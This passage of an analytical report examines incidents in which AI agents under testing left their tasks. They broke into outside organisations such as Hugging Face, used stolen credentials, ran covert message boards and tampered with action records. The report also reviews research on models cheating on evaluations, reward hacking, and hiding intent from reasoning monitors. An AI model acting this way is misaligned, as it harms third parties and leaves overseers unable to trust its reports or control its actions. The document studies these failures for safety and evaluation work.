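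More relevant evidence appeared four days before the incident's first unsanctioned actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* dates AISI's findings on cheating to that Tuesday in July, the same day as OpenAI's disclosure. The findings included the attempt on the institute's own testing systems, so AISI knew that agents would use an internet connection in ways it had not intended. It was still running its ranges with the connection open.

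AISI could not have told from the cheating rates which model to worry about. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, the lowest of the five rates The Next Web listed. Yet Mythos 5, a newer model in the same family as Mythos Preview, took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in July. A cheating rate measures only how often a model breaks the rules, so it can stay low while the worst violations become much more serious.

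### The signals that were missed

OpenAI had more warning than AISI, over a longer period. Its technical report lists several events that, in retrospect, look like rehearsals for the Hugging Face attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, during training | The report mentions no response |
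| 13 May | Used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file, during training | The report mentions no response |
| Around 26 May | Posted messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during ExploitGym | Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Used the package service so heavily that it failed | Staff found that someone had taken control of the service, shut it down and made repairs |
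| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again within about a day of the restart | Staff did not connect the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July |

The May events are easier to interpret now than they were then. An agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file does not look like the start of an attack on another company, and OpenAI was running training on a very large scale. The response to the alert on 27 June is harder to excuse. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

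OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that signs of hacking look normal during a hacking test, so an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere seems to confirm that the test is working. When the service broke down a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

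In early July, OpenAI treated the problem as faulty software. It blocked the weaknesses it had found, removed a login that all the agents shared and reported a flaw to the software's developer. Then it restarted the tests with many of the same impossible tasks, and the agents still had reason to look for another way out. They found a different flaw almost at once. Better repairs might have delayed them, but their behaviour in June was already a reason to examine the tasks and the models as well as the software.

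OpenAI has since conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. When it later reviewed training records, it found that the model behind most of the attack had increasingly probed its surroundings during part of its training. The evidence existed before the July tests began, but nobody had searched for it systematically.

Anthropic's failure was different. It has not described any alerts that its staff ignored, and its models' break-ins went unnoticed until it began reviewing old records in late July. But Anthropic knew its models could behave this way, because in April it had published examples from early versions of Mythos Preview. It did not check then whether something similar had happened in its outside supplier's tests.

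Other companies had relevant experience too. In July, Xbow, whose AI agents look for security holes in clients' systems with their permission, disclosed an accident from seven months earlier. According to Axios, it had forgotten to switch on its safety guardrails during a lab test. Its agent broke into a system, stole credentials, and used them to explore the target's internal messaging and cloud accounts. The break-in was not very surprising, since Xbow builds agents to do that, but the agent's next steps closely resemble what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Xbow disclosed the case only after OpenAI had disclosed its own, so it came too late to serve as a warning.

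### Who was surprised

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the break-in an "attack unlike anything we've seen before" and found it "quite mind-blowing" that this had happened autonomously. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told that team to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". Anthropic's own models had already broken into real organisations, so Graham's reaction shows how little even a specialist at a leading developer knew about what had happened in its own tests.

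Others had expected something like this. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models for developers, told Axios that models have gamed their safety tests before and that the consequences are becoming more severe as the models improve. Willison was also unsurprised by AISI's incident. Their views are largely compatible with Delangue's. Canal and Willison were talking about whether a capable model might break the rules when given the chance, and there was ample evidence for that before July. Delangue was reacting to a long attack that hundreds of agents had carried out together, and no published case came close to that scale.

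Limited testing time may be part of the problem. Canal said that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before its release and now sometimes have only five days. By comparison, some of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months.

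## How often do models leave the task, and what does this do to measures of their ability?

In AISI's July 2026 study of five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models tried to cheat in roughly one in ten runs of ordinary hacking tests. Other researchers' rates range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because they counted different things or gave models tasks with no honest solution. Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, its estimate of the model's ability varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted the cheating.

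### AISI's five models

AISI counts any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

A second AI model, acting as a monitor, read the reasoning and actions of each run and marked whether the model under test had cheated at any point. A run counts once whether it contains one attempt or fifty, and whether or not any of them worked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

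| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Decoder gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, which had 475. With that many runs, chance alone could move the rate by about three percentage points either way. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

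AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. To estimate how much it missed, AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified, but did not include the result in its post. If the monitor caught four out of five cheating runs, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%. False alarms would raise the measured rates, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them. But because about nine in ten runs contained no detected cheating, wrongly flagging just 2% of honest runs would add almost two percentage points to a model's rate. The rates are lower bounds only if the monitor missed more cheating runs than the number of honest runs it wrongly flagged.

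The monitor also had less reasoning to read for some models than for others. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 determines when to write out its reasoning, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated. A monitor can recognise an attack on the wrong machine from the actions alone, but subtler shortcuts are harder to spot without the reasoning. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from the monitoring.

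The models also cheated in different ways. OpenAI's models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the most. The Claude models more often bypassed their sandbox's restrictions. In a single cheating rate, looking up an answer counts the same as attacking the computer that hosts the test.

As far as AISI knows, none of this cheating inflated the scores it has published. Its staff check for this by reading transcripts by hand, which slows down its results. AISI expects these checks to become less reliable as models improve.

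### Attempts and successes

The US counterpart of AISI's study counted only cheating that worked, and its rates are much lower. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at CAISI, NIST's AI centre, using an AI tool to find possible cases and people to confirm each success. Models had passed by cheating in 0.3% of the records for the hacking exercises in Cybench, and in about 0.3% for SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. The share was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack servers through known flaws.

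The higher figure for CVE-Bench is probably due more to the test than to the models. CAISI used only 15 tasks, so one badly designed task can change the result considerably, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them.

Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks. No guess worked. For the models that guessed in most attempts, the cheating rate on the same records is below 1% if failed guesses are excluded and above 50% if they are included. AISI's rates fall in between because AISI counts failed attempts but used different tasks, rules and models.

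CAISI had collected the records for other purposes, with different models and numbers of runs on each test, and warns against treating the results as definitive for any model. The newest model it names is GPT-5, so the figures are also a poor guide to the models of 2026. But unlike a rate of attempts alone, they show that a test's scores can be mostly valid even when models often try to cheat, if its designers have blocked the methods that would work.

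### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created impossible tasks by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. For example, a description might call for a function that returns 4 while the test requires 5. The researchers told models to follow the description, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

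GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, single-file problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. With one wrong value and similar rules, it therefore cheated about 26 times as often on the large-project tasks as on the short problems.

The wording of the instructions mattered just as much on some tasks. Every version told the model not to modify the tests. On the short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest version also told it to stop and report any faulty test, and GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under looser wording to 1%. On the large projects, the strict wording only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%.

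Letting models end a faulty task by asking for human help worked better there. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, it cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This is relevant to at least one of the real break-ins. Before the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside party's machine, it had repeatedly tried to abort its task, but the command didn't work.

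Ivanov (2025), in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, tested whether a clear ban and a threat would be enough to stop models from cheating. He ran each of seven models 25 times on a five-question quiz about invented facts. Each question offered answers A to D, but the program accepted only F. The prompt forbade cheating, told the model it was under surveillance, and warned that breaking the rules meant automatic failure.

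OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 of its runs and succeeded in 3, while o3 tried in 4 and succeeded in 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated in most of its runs, and the other models rarely or never did. In some runs, a model found the accepted answers but then gave up, saying the quiz was impossible. Ivanov concedes that the setup was artificial and looked like a test, with the answers in an easily accessible folder. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would cheat in ordinary work, but they do show that even a clear ban does not stop every model.

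For a newer experiment in *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) chose 20 difficult tasks from three large public software projects. Models could solve the tasks honestly but had no answer to find. Each project had since published a fix, but Gui removed it from the models' copy and blocked the internet. Nine models attempted each task three times, and almost all of them searched for the missing fix. They typically began with honest work and searched when they got stuck, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the computer.

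The models differed greatly. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine of the ten tasks from two of the projects, while Kimi K2.7 Code searched in only one. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged on only one of all 20 tasks, which was about a failed software build. All nine models inspected the installed packages in that task, and Gui accepts that this was probably ordinary engineering. Elsewhere, Gui counts listing the computer's system folders among the most severe kinds of cheating, although programmers also do this for innocent reasons. The rates for the other models may therefore be somewhat too high.

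Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but 60 runs of one model on one kind of task can't support such a broad conclusion. Claude Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's July tests is strong evidence against it. Gui did not test any OpenAI models.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI and Ivanov each found no clear trend in either direction. In Ivanov's tests, o3 cheated much less than the weaker o4-mini.

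These studies probably disagree partly because they measure cheating differently. In ImpossibleBench, a model's cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks it passes. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest, so the rate tends to rise with ability even if willingness to cheat stays the same.

In ordinary tests, greater ability can have the opposite effect. Suppose two models each try to cheat on half of the tasks they can't solve. If the weaker model can't solve 40% of tasks and the stronger one can't solve 20%, they try to cheat on 20% and 10% of all tasks, respectively. The stronger model looks better behaved, but it is just as willing to cheat when it can't solve a task. This fits Gui's finding that models tended to search more on harder tasks. However, he judged difficulty by how much a model's scores varied between attempts, which doesn't count tasks that models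 always fail as hard.

AISI infers that cheating depends substantially on the details of training, including alignment training, and not on ability alone. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Claude models, which is consistent with this. But these five leading models from two developers cover a narrow range of ability, so AISI could easily have missed a trend that would appear across a wider range.

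### How cheating changes a score

Undetected cheating usually makes a score too high. CAISI's *Background* reports that Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models looking up test answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the tests. Gui cites the coding company Cursor, which similarly found that one leading model had recovered the published fix in most of the tasks it passed.

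Wijk and colleagues report that the creators of ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. An agent that followed the rules could therefore pass at most 60% to 70% of the tasks. If the July agents had submitted the flags they had learned to generate, they could have scored 100%.

#### Three estimates for one model

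After testers detect cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR faced this decision when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

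METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
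| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the tasks it cheated on are excluded. Any of these rates may differ from the model's real ability, which depends on how many of those four tasks it could have solved honestly, and the results don't show that.

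METR's time horizon is especially sensitive to results on long tasks because the test has few of them. After an update in January, it had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). A few successes or failures among these can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%. If the model passes most of the long tasks, the curve may not reach 50% within the tested range, and the estimate becomes an extrapolation. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the estimate had an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

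METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied. That judgement was sensible, but it was a weaker check than METR had intended, because a test like this is supposed to show when a model departs from the trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

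Later results make the highest estimate look implausible. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of harder tasks and estimated that the best public models could manage tasks up to 27 hours long. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but it seems unlikely that Sol could manage tasks ten times as long five months earlier.

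The choice of method also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other methods would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. If a tester doesn't look for cheating, models that don't cheat are at a disadvantage, because they fail tasks that other models pass by breaking the rules.

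### Ability that the tests miss

METR's usual method can also make a score too low, because it counts a cheated task as a failure even if the model could have solved it properly. Extracting hidden code from a test environment takes skill too, but the software score doesn't measure it.

The Hugging Face incident is the most extreme example. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, so anyone reading only the ExploitGym results would not have known about it. Tests that accept only the intended route measure one skill well, but they can badly underestimate what a model could do to a real target, where it can use any route that works.

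Impossible tasks also lower every honest score. Mythos Preview captured 157 honest flags, about 17% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. If 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, it solved roughly 25% to 29% of the solvable ones.

Preventing cheating can have a similar drawback. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also lost some of their honest performance, because programmers normally use tests to check their work. Giving the models read-only access to the files restored their honest performance but left other ways to cheat.

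A tester who gives models more time and more attempts gets closer to measuring their full ability but also gives them more opportunities to leave the task. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the honest pass rate on the original software tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the impossible versions from 33% to 38%, averaged over all their models.

#### Many agents at once

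Most tests run each agent alone and report how often it succeeds, which can miss abilities that appear only in a group. Suppose an attack needs two discoveries, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. Its chance of making both is 1 in a million. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes both is about 0.1%.

If the agents share what they find, only one of them needs to make the first discovery, and any of them can then make the second. Each discovery has about a 70% chance of being made, so the agents have about a 49% chance of completing the attack. A test with ten separate runs would almost certainly show no successes. This calculation assumes that the agents' efforts are independent, which is unlikely for copies of the same model, but it shows why sharing matters much more than the number of agents alone.

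Wijk and colleagues think only the group on the July message board could have reached certain milestones, including building solvable versions of many impossible targets. The agents then tried to get the test to use these versions. To find out whether this worked, an agent had to take down its own target, which would almost certainly make it fail its task if the replacement didn't load. A lone agent would have had little reason to try, but the group had recruiters that looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk.

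The judgement that a lone agent could not have got as far is based on transcripts, without a comparison with agents working alone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more experiments to know how difficult the milestones were. They also can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Individual ability clearly mattered too, since a single agent found both the Hugging Face login details and the first way into the company's production servers.

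### Why incident counts are a poor guide

Public incidents can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave in everyday use. METR (2026) keeps a collection of cases in which agents went beyond their limits or acted deceptively, drawn from companies' published and private reports and from its own tests. The collection helps show what models can do, but it is not a random sample, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear more often than one that does neither.

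The test conditions were also unusual, because models in ordinary products work under more safeguards and usually on less frustrating tasks. But people use models far more often in products than in tests, so even a very low rate of such behaviour could produce many incidents. The rate also depends on how serious the counted behaviour is. AISI detected cheating in about a tenth of its runs, whereas Anthropic's first review found three break-ins at real organisations among 141,006 runs. These figures are compatible because most cheating affects nobody outside the test.

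All of these counts are less certain because some cases go undetected. Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors on transcripts in which they knew the model had cheated. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on large software projects. Agents in the 2026 incidents worked on longer and more complicated tasks than either, so monitors may well have missed a larger share.

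The measured rate can depend as much on how the behavior is defined as on the monitor. In the July transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of agents clearly showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of interference with the scorer. When Wijk and colleagues searched for records that agents had actually falsified, they missed falsification by the agent that founded the message board.

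Even a falling count would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't get in an ordinary check before release.

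## Why do models take up sub-goals that nobody specified?

Nearly every unrequested step in the 2026 incidents served a goal that someone else had set. Mythos 5 sought a phone number only so that it could publish a package that might get it into its target. OpenAI's agents collected strangers' logins because these could lead to clues about their test. In both cases the testers had set the goal of finding a flag and left the agent to work out how to do it.

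The same few things tend to be useful for hard goals, mainly information, time and access to more machines. This helps explain why models from different companies took up similar sub-goals. But most agents with hard tasks didn't break into anything, so usefulness can't be the whole explanation. What training had rewarded and the situation these agents were in probably explain the rest.

### Means and ends

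An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential account of such goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers counteract these tendencies. For example, he wrote that without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines. Nobody would have given it these aims, but it would win more games if it stayed on and had more computing power.

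The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called some instrumental goals "convergent" because reaching them makes an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, improving technology and acquiring resources, which can reasonably include logins and internet access.

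These arguments help predict which sub-goals models will pursue, but not how often a given model will pursue them. That depends on how much extra access would help with the task, and on how much weight the model gives to other things, such as rules. Breaking into a server doesn't help an agent that can repair a program with the files it has, but it might help a lot if the task is impossible without more access. Omohundro and Bostrom were also thinking of systems that consistently pursue a stable goal, and it is unclear how well this describes a language model.

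The July agents fit the prediction about resources better than the one about self-preservation. Some of them crashed their own runs in experiments that helped other agents. Bostrom's version allows for this, since staying in operation is useful to an agent only if it serves the goal, and an agent that expected to fail anyway would lose little by stopping. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit its task before it broke into anything.

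If access was only a means, agents should have lost interest in it once it stopped being useful. One case fits this fairly well. The agent that took over much of the organising on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems also supplied the ExploitGym targets, because agents could then have swapped in easier ones. It assigned others to look for a connection, but they found none. Wijk and colleagues report that it then seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

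OpenAI describes other agents that stopped reasoning about their own task and instead began gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Bostrom's argument is consistent with this too, because general-purpose resources are worth having before an agent knows how it will use them. A simpler explanation is that these agents were by then following one another.

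### How training strengthens the habit

An agent can work out that access would be useful and still not try to get it. Reinforcement learning can make seeking access a habit, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its training records for early signs of the behaviour and published several examples, most of them unrelated to hacking.

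On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet connection. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online by breaking into the package service, one of the few tools it had, but failed. Four days later, in another training run, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it.

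Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with an "updated" time of noon on a particular day in April 2025. The interface it had been given couldn't set the time. The agent searched its environment and found that one of its tools had far more control over the machine than the tool needed. It used that control to change the time and received a reward.

A third task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it found a weakness that let it obtain the original, copied this into its answer and was rewarded for that as well.

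OpenAI does not mention any reward for the agent with the spreadsheet. The agent's attempt is evidence that a model can come up with the idea of a break-in during ordinary office work. The other two cases are more worrying as explanations of what happened in July, because in those cases the scorer rewarded the workaround and training made similar behaviour more likely.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a model's actions in certain contexts and gain or lose influence through selection. One such pattern might be "if a tool is missing, look for another way in". It would produce the behaviour in all three cases even if the model had no lasting desire for access, and each reward would give it more influence.

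#### What rose during training

OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the internal research model. It was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or not working as expected. Cheating also rose during the runs behind the incident, though the vast majority of it was simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages at a roughly constant rate, but the more serious messages, in which they shared data, rose sharply.

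Reinforcement would produce a rise like this, but growing ability might too. A model that is getting better at everything will find more weaknesses even if it looks for them no more often. OpenAI could separate the two effects by repeating part of the training with the faulty tasks repaired, but it has not published such a comparison. Reinforcement is still a likely contributor, because training rewarded at least some of this behaviour.

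The training also has a more specific link to the attack. The internal research model was in training during the weeks when agents were using the package service as a message board and a way onto the internet. By the time its agents encountered the rebuilt service in July, they may already have learned from training that such a service could be used in these ways.

OpenAI traces the message boards to a collaboration tool it built for its models. It trains them to work together through this tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. Often an agent would leave a note for itself in a shared system as a memory aid. Another agent would find the note, infer that others were around and reply. Training then rewarded some of these exchanges, which OpenAI thinks made the July message board a more obvious idea to the models.

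#### A worked example

Training can favour a route that nearly always fails. Suppose an agent has a task it can't complete as intended. It can stop, which earns 0, or try an unintended route, which has a 2% chance of working and earns 1 if it does. If the agent stops in 500 of 1,000 attempts and tries the route in the other 500, about ten attempts earn a reward, all of them through the unintended route. Failing on that route earns 0, the same as stopping, so the reward never favours stopping.

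Let *p* be the share of attempts that take the route. In a common simplified model of this kind of training, *p* changes at each step in proportion to

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward for the route − average reward for stopping).

The route earns 0.02 on average and stopping earns 0, so the last factor is positive and *p* grows. Its growth rate also depends on the product of the first two factors, which is about 0.01 when 1% of attempts take the route and 0.25 when half of them do. The habit grows about 25 times as fast in the second case, so it can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

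Now suppose the agent earns 0.1 for stopping and reporting that the task is broken. The last factor becomes 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, so training now pushes against the route four times as hard as it previously pushed towards it. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that apply this principle by rewarding a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Choosing the size of that reward is harder than the example suggests. At 0.1, the route has the higher expected reward as soon as its chance of success exceeds 10%, so a reward that restrains one model may be too small to restrain a more capable successor. With a much larger reward, such as 0.5, an agent with a 30% chance of honestly solving a hard task would do better to declare it broken. The grader can prevent this by rewarding only reports of real faults, but then somebody has to know which tasks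 are faulty. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident because it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

Catching the cheating doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a monitor catches half the successful attempts and cancels their reward, the route still earns 0.01 on average, so training still encourages it. Only a penalty for cheating, or a reward for stopping, would discourage it. But penalties can also lead models to hide their cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier research in which developers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Agents under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intention.

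#### Limits of the example

The example assumes that agents sometimes try the route. If *p* is zero, the formula gives no change, because training can't reward an action that the model never takes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with a game in which a model can use a familiar key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer. Training generally moved models towards the better choice. But when models rarely switched to the hammer to begin with, training cut that small probability by between a quarter and a half.

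Very rare break-out attempts could die out in the same way. But the hammer became rarer because the key kept earning rewards, and no honest method earns rewards on an impossible task. The pressure against breaking out would have to come from other tasks, where honest work succeeds. Even rare behavior can also succeed a few times when training is large, and OpenAI's later review covered millions of attempts. If the model tried to break out in one of every 10,000 attempts and succeeded in 2% of those cases, a million attempts would still include about two successes for training to reinforce.

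Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify the pressure that makes an unwanted trait spread, so that developers can act on the cause. For the July behaviour, that would mean finding out how much came from faulty tasks and how much carried over from, say, training in collaboration. OpenAI's published charts can't separate these two sources.

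Variety in the training tasks may matter as well. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward, as opposed to learning behaviour that earns it without such reasoning. Something similar could be true of access. A trick that works on one task is useless on the next, whereas looking for a way around a missing tool pays off on many. (Whether models come to seek reward as such is a separate and disputed question. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce an earlier finding of this kind on Olmo 3, an openly documented model.)

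### The tasks that no model had solved

Training made the models prone to taking up unrequested sub-goals, and ExploitGym gave them many opportunities to do so. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

If that figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks on the board, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the total. At most about 15 of the other 700 tasks, which some model had solved before, would then have come up, so an agent working on one of those was very unlikely to end up there.

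ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, but only 198 went unsolved. Perhaps the estimate is too high. Or OpenAI's models may have reached correct flags on some of the impossible tasks by another route, which OpenAI's version of the scorer would have accepted. In that case, some of the 700 "solved" tasks would also have taught the models to leave the intended path, or at least given them credit for doing so. OpenAI does not say which explanation is right.

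The kind of task also influenced where the agents looked. Each target was existing software, so a stuck agent often thought of downloading another version or searching online for instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, this led agents to the package service, where they could find the message board. Equally persistent agents might have found nothing if they had faced a different sort of impossible task and had no shared service.

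The agents kept going even after they had the flags because they falsely believed that the scorer would check their methods. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about how the test works "metagaming", and says it caused much of the agents' later work at Hugging Face. Learning how the scorer worked was useful only if it did check their methods. If OpenAI had told the agents that the scorer only compared two strings, most of them would have had little reason to attack anyone, though they would also have cheated on the test easily.

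### Time and effort

OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far higher than in any of its products. It found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board, and those with extremely large amounts drove most of the incident. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the models rarely gave up, and turned to increasingly risky methods as the obvious ones failed.

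Part of this effect would appear even if agents never became more willing to take risks. An agent with a constant 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work would find it in about 5% of five-hour runs and about 40% of fifty-hour runs. Agents with easy tasks also finish early, so most of those still running after a day are stuck. The relationship between effort and misconduct therefore reflects at least longer exposure and harder tasks, and possibly also a change in agents' behaviour as they run out of ideas.

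Individual transcripts offer some evidence of such a change. The founder of the main board worked on its assigned target for a long time without success before asking other agents for help, and so did Opus 4.7 before turning to a real company. But Mythos 5 left its exercise almost at once, so a long period of failure isn't necessary.

This is awkward for developers because persistence is part of what customers pay for. A model that gives up after the first error is of little use for a week-long project. OpenAI makes the same point about shortcuts, which a good agent should often find. A clever workaround and an unauthorised one can receive the same training signal unless the scorer also examines the method.

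### Unclear limits

AISI gives similar causes for its own incident, even though most of the behaviour there came from another developer's model. The institute cites a persistent agent, a hard task and an open connection, as well as the lack of any specific instruction against misusing the internet or deceiving people.

Unclear limits explain the Hugging Face attack less well. At least for the test itself, OpenAI's instructions clearly allowed only one route to the flag, and the agents discussed this restriction at length while they looked for ways around it. Both incidents involved a persistent agent, a task it couldn't finish and some way out.

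Vaid's experiments show that agents can also break a clear rule much more often when another sentence seems to undercut it. He gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 33% broke it in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

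Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents any code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. The sentence described how the check worked and didn't permit cheating. Yet agents behaved as though it did, or at least as though passing the check mattered more than the rule.

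### The influence of other agents

Once hundreds of agents were exchanging messages, they could also pick up sub-goals from one another. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by others. One agent planned to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but hesitated because its task didn't cover real outside systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on, although the sender had no more authority than it did.

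Agents also sometimes restrained one another. When one proposed emailing the real owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to write without explicit consent. Some agents read the board, judged the activity to be wrong and left. A few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. But more than 90% of the board's established agents joined the attack.

That figure alone can't show that agents influenced one another. They ran on the same two models, had similar tasks and were stuck in similar ways, so many might have made the same choice independently. Vaid's work is useful here because he controlled what each agent saw. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models.

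#### How cheating spread

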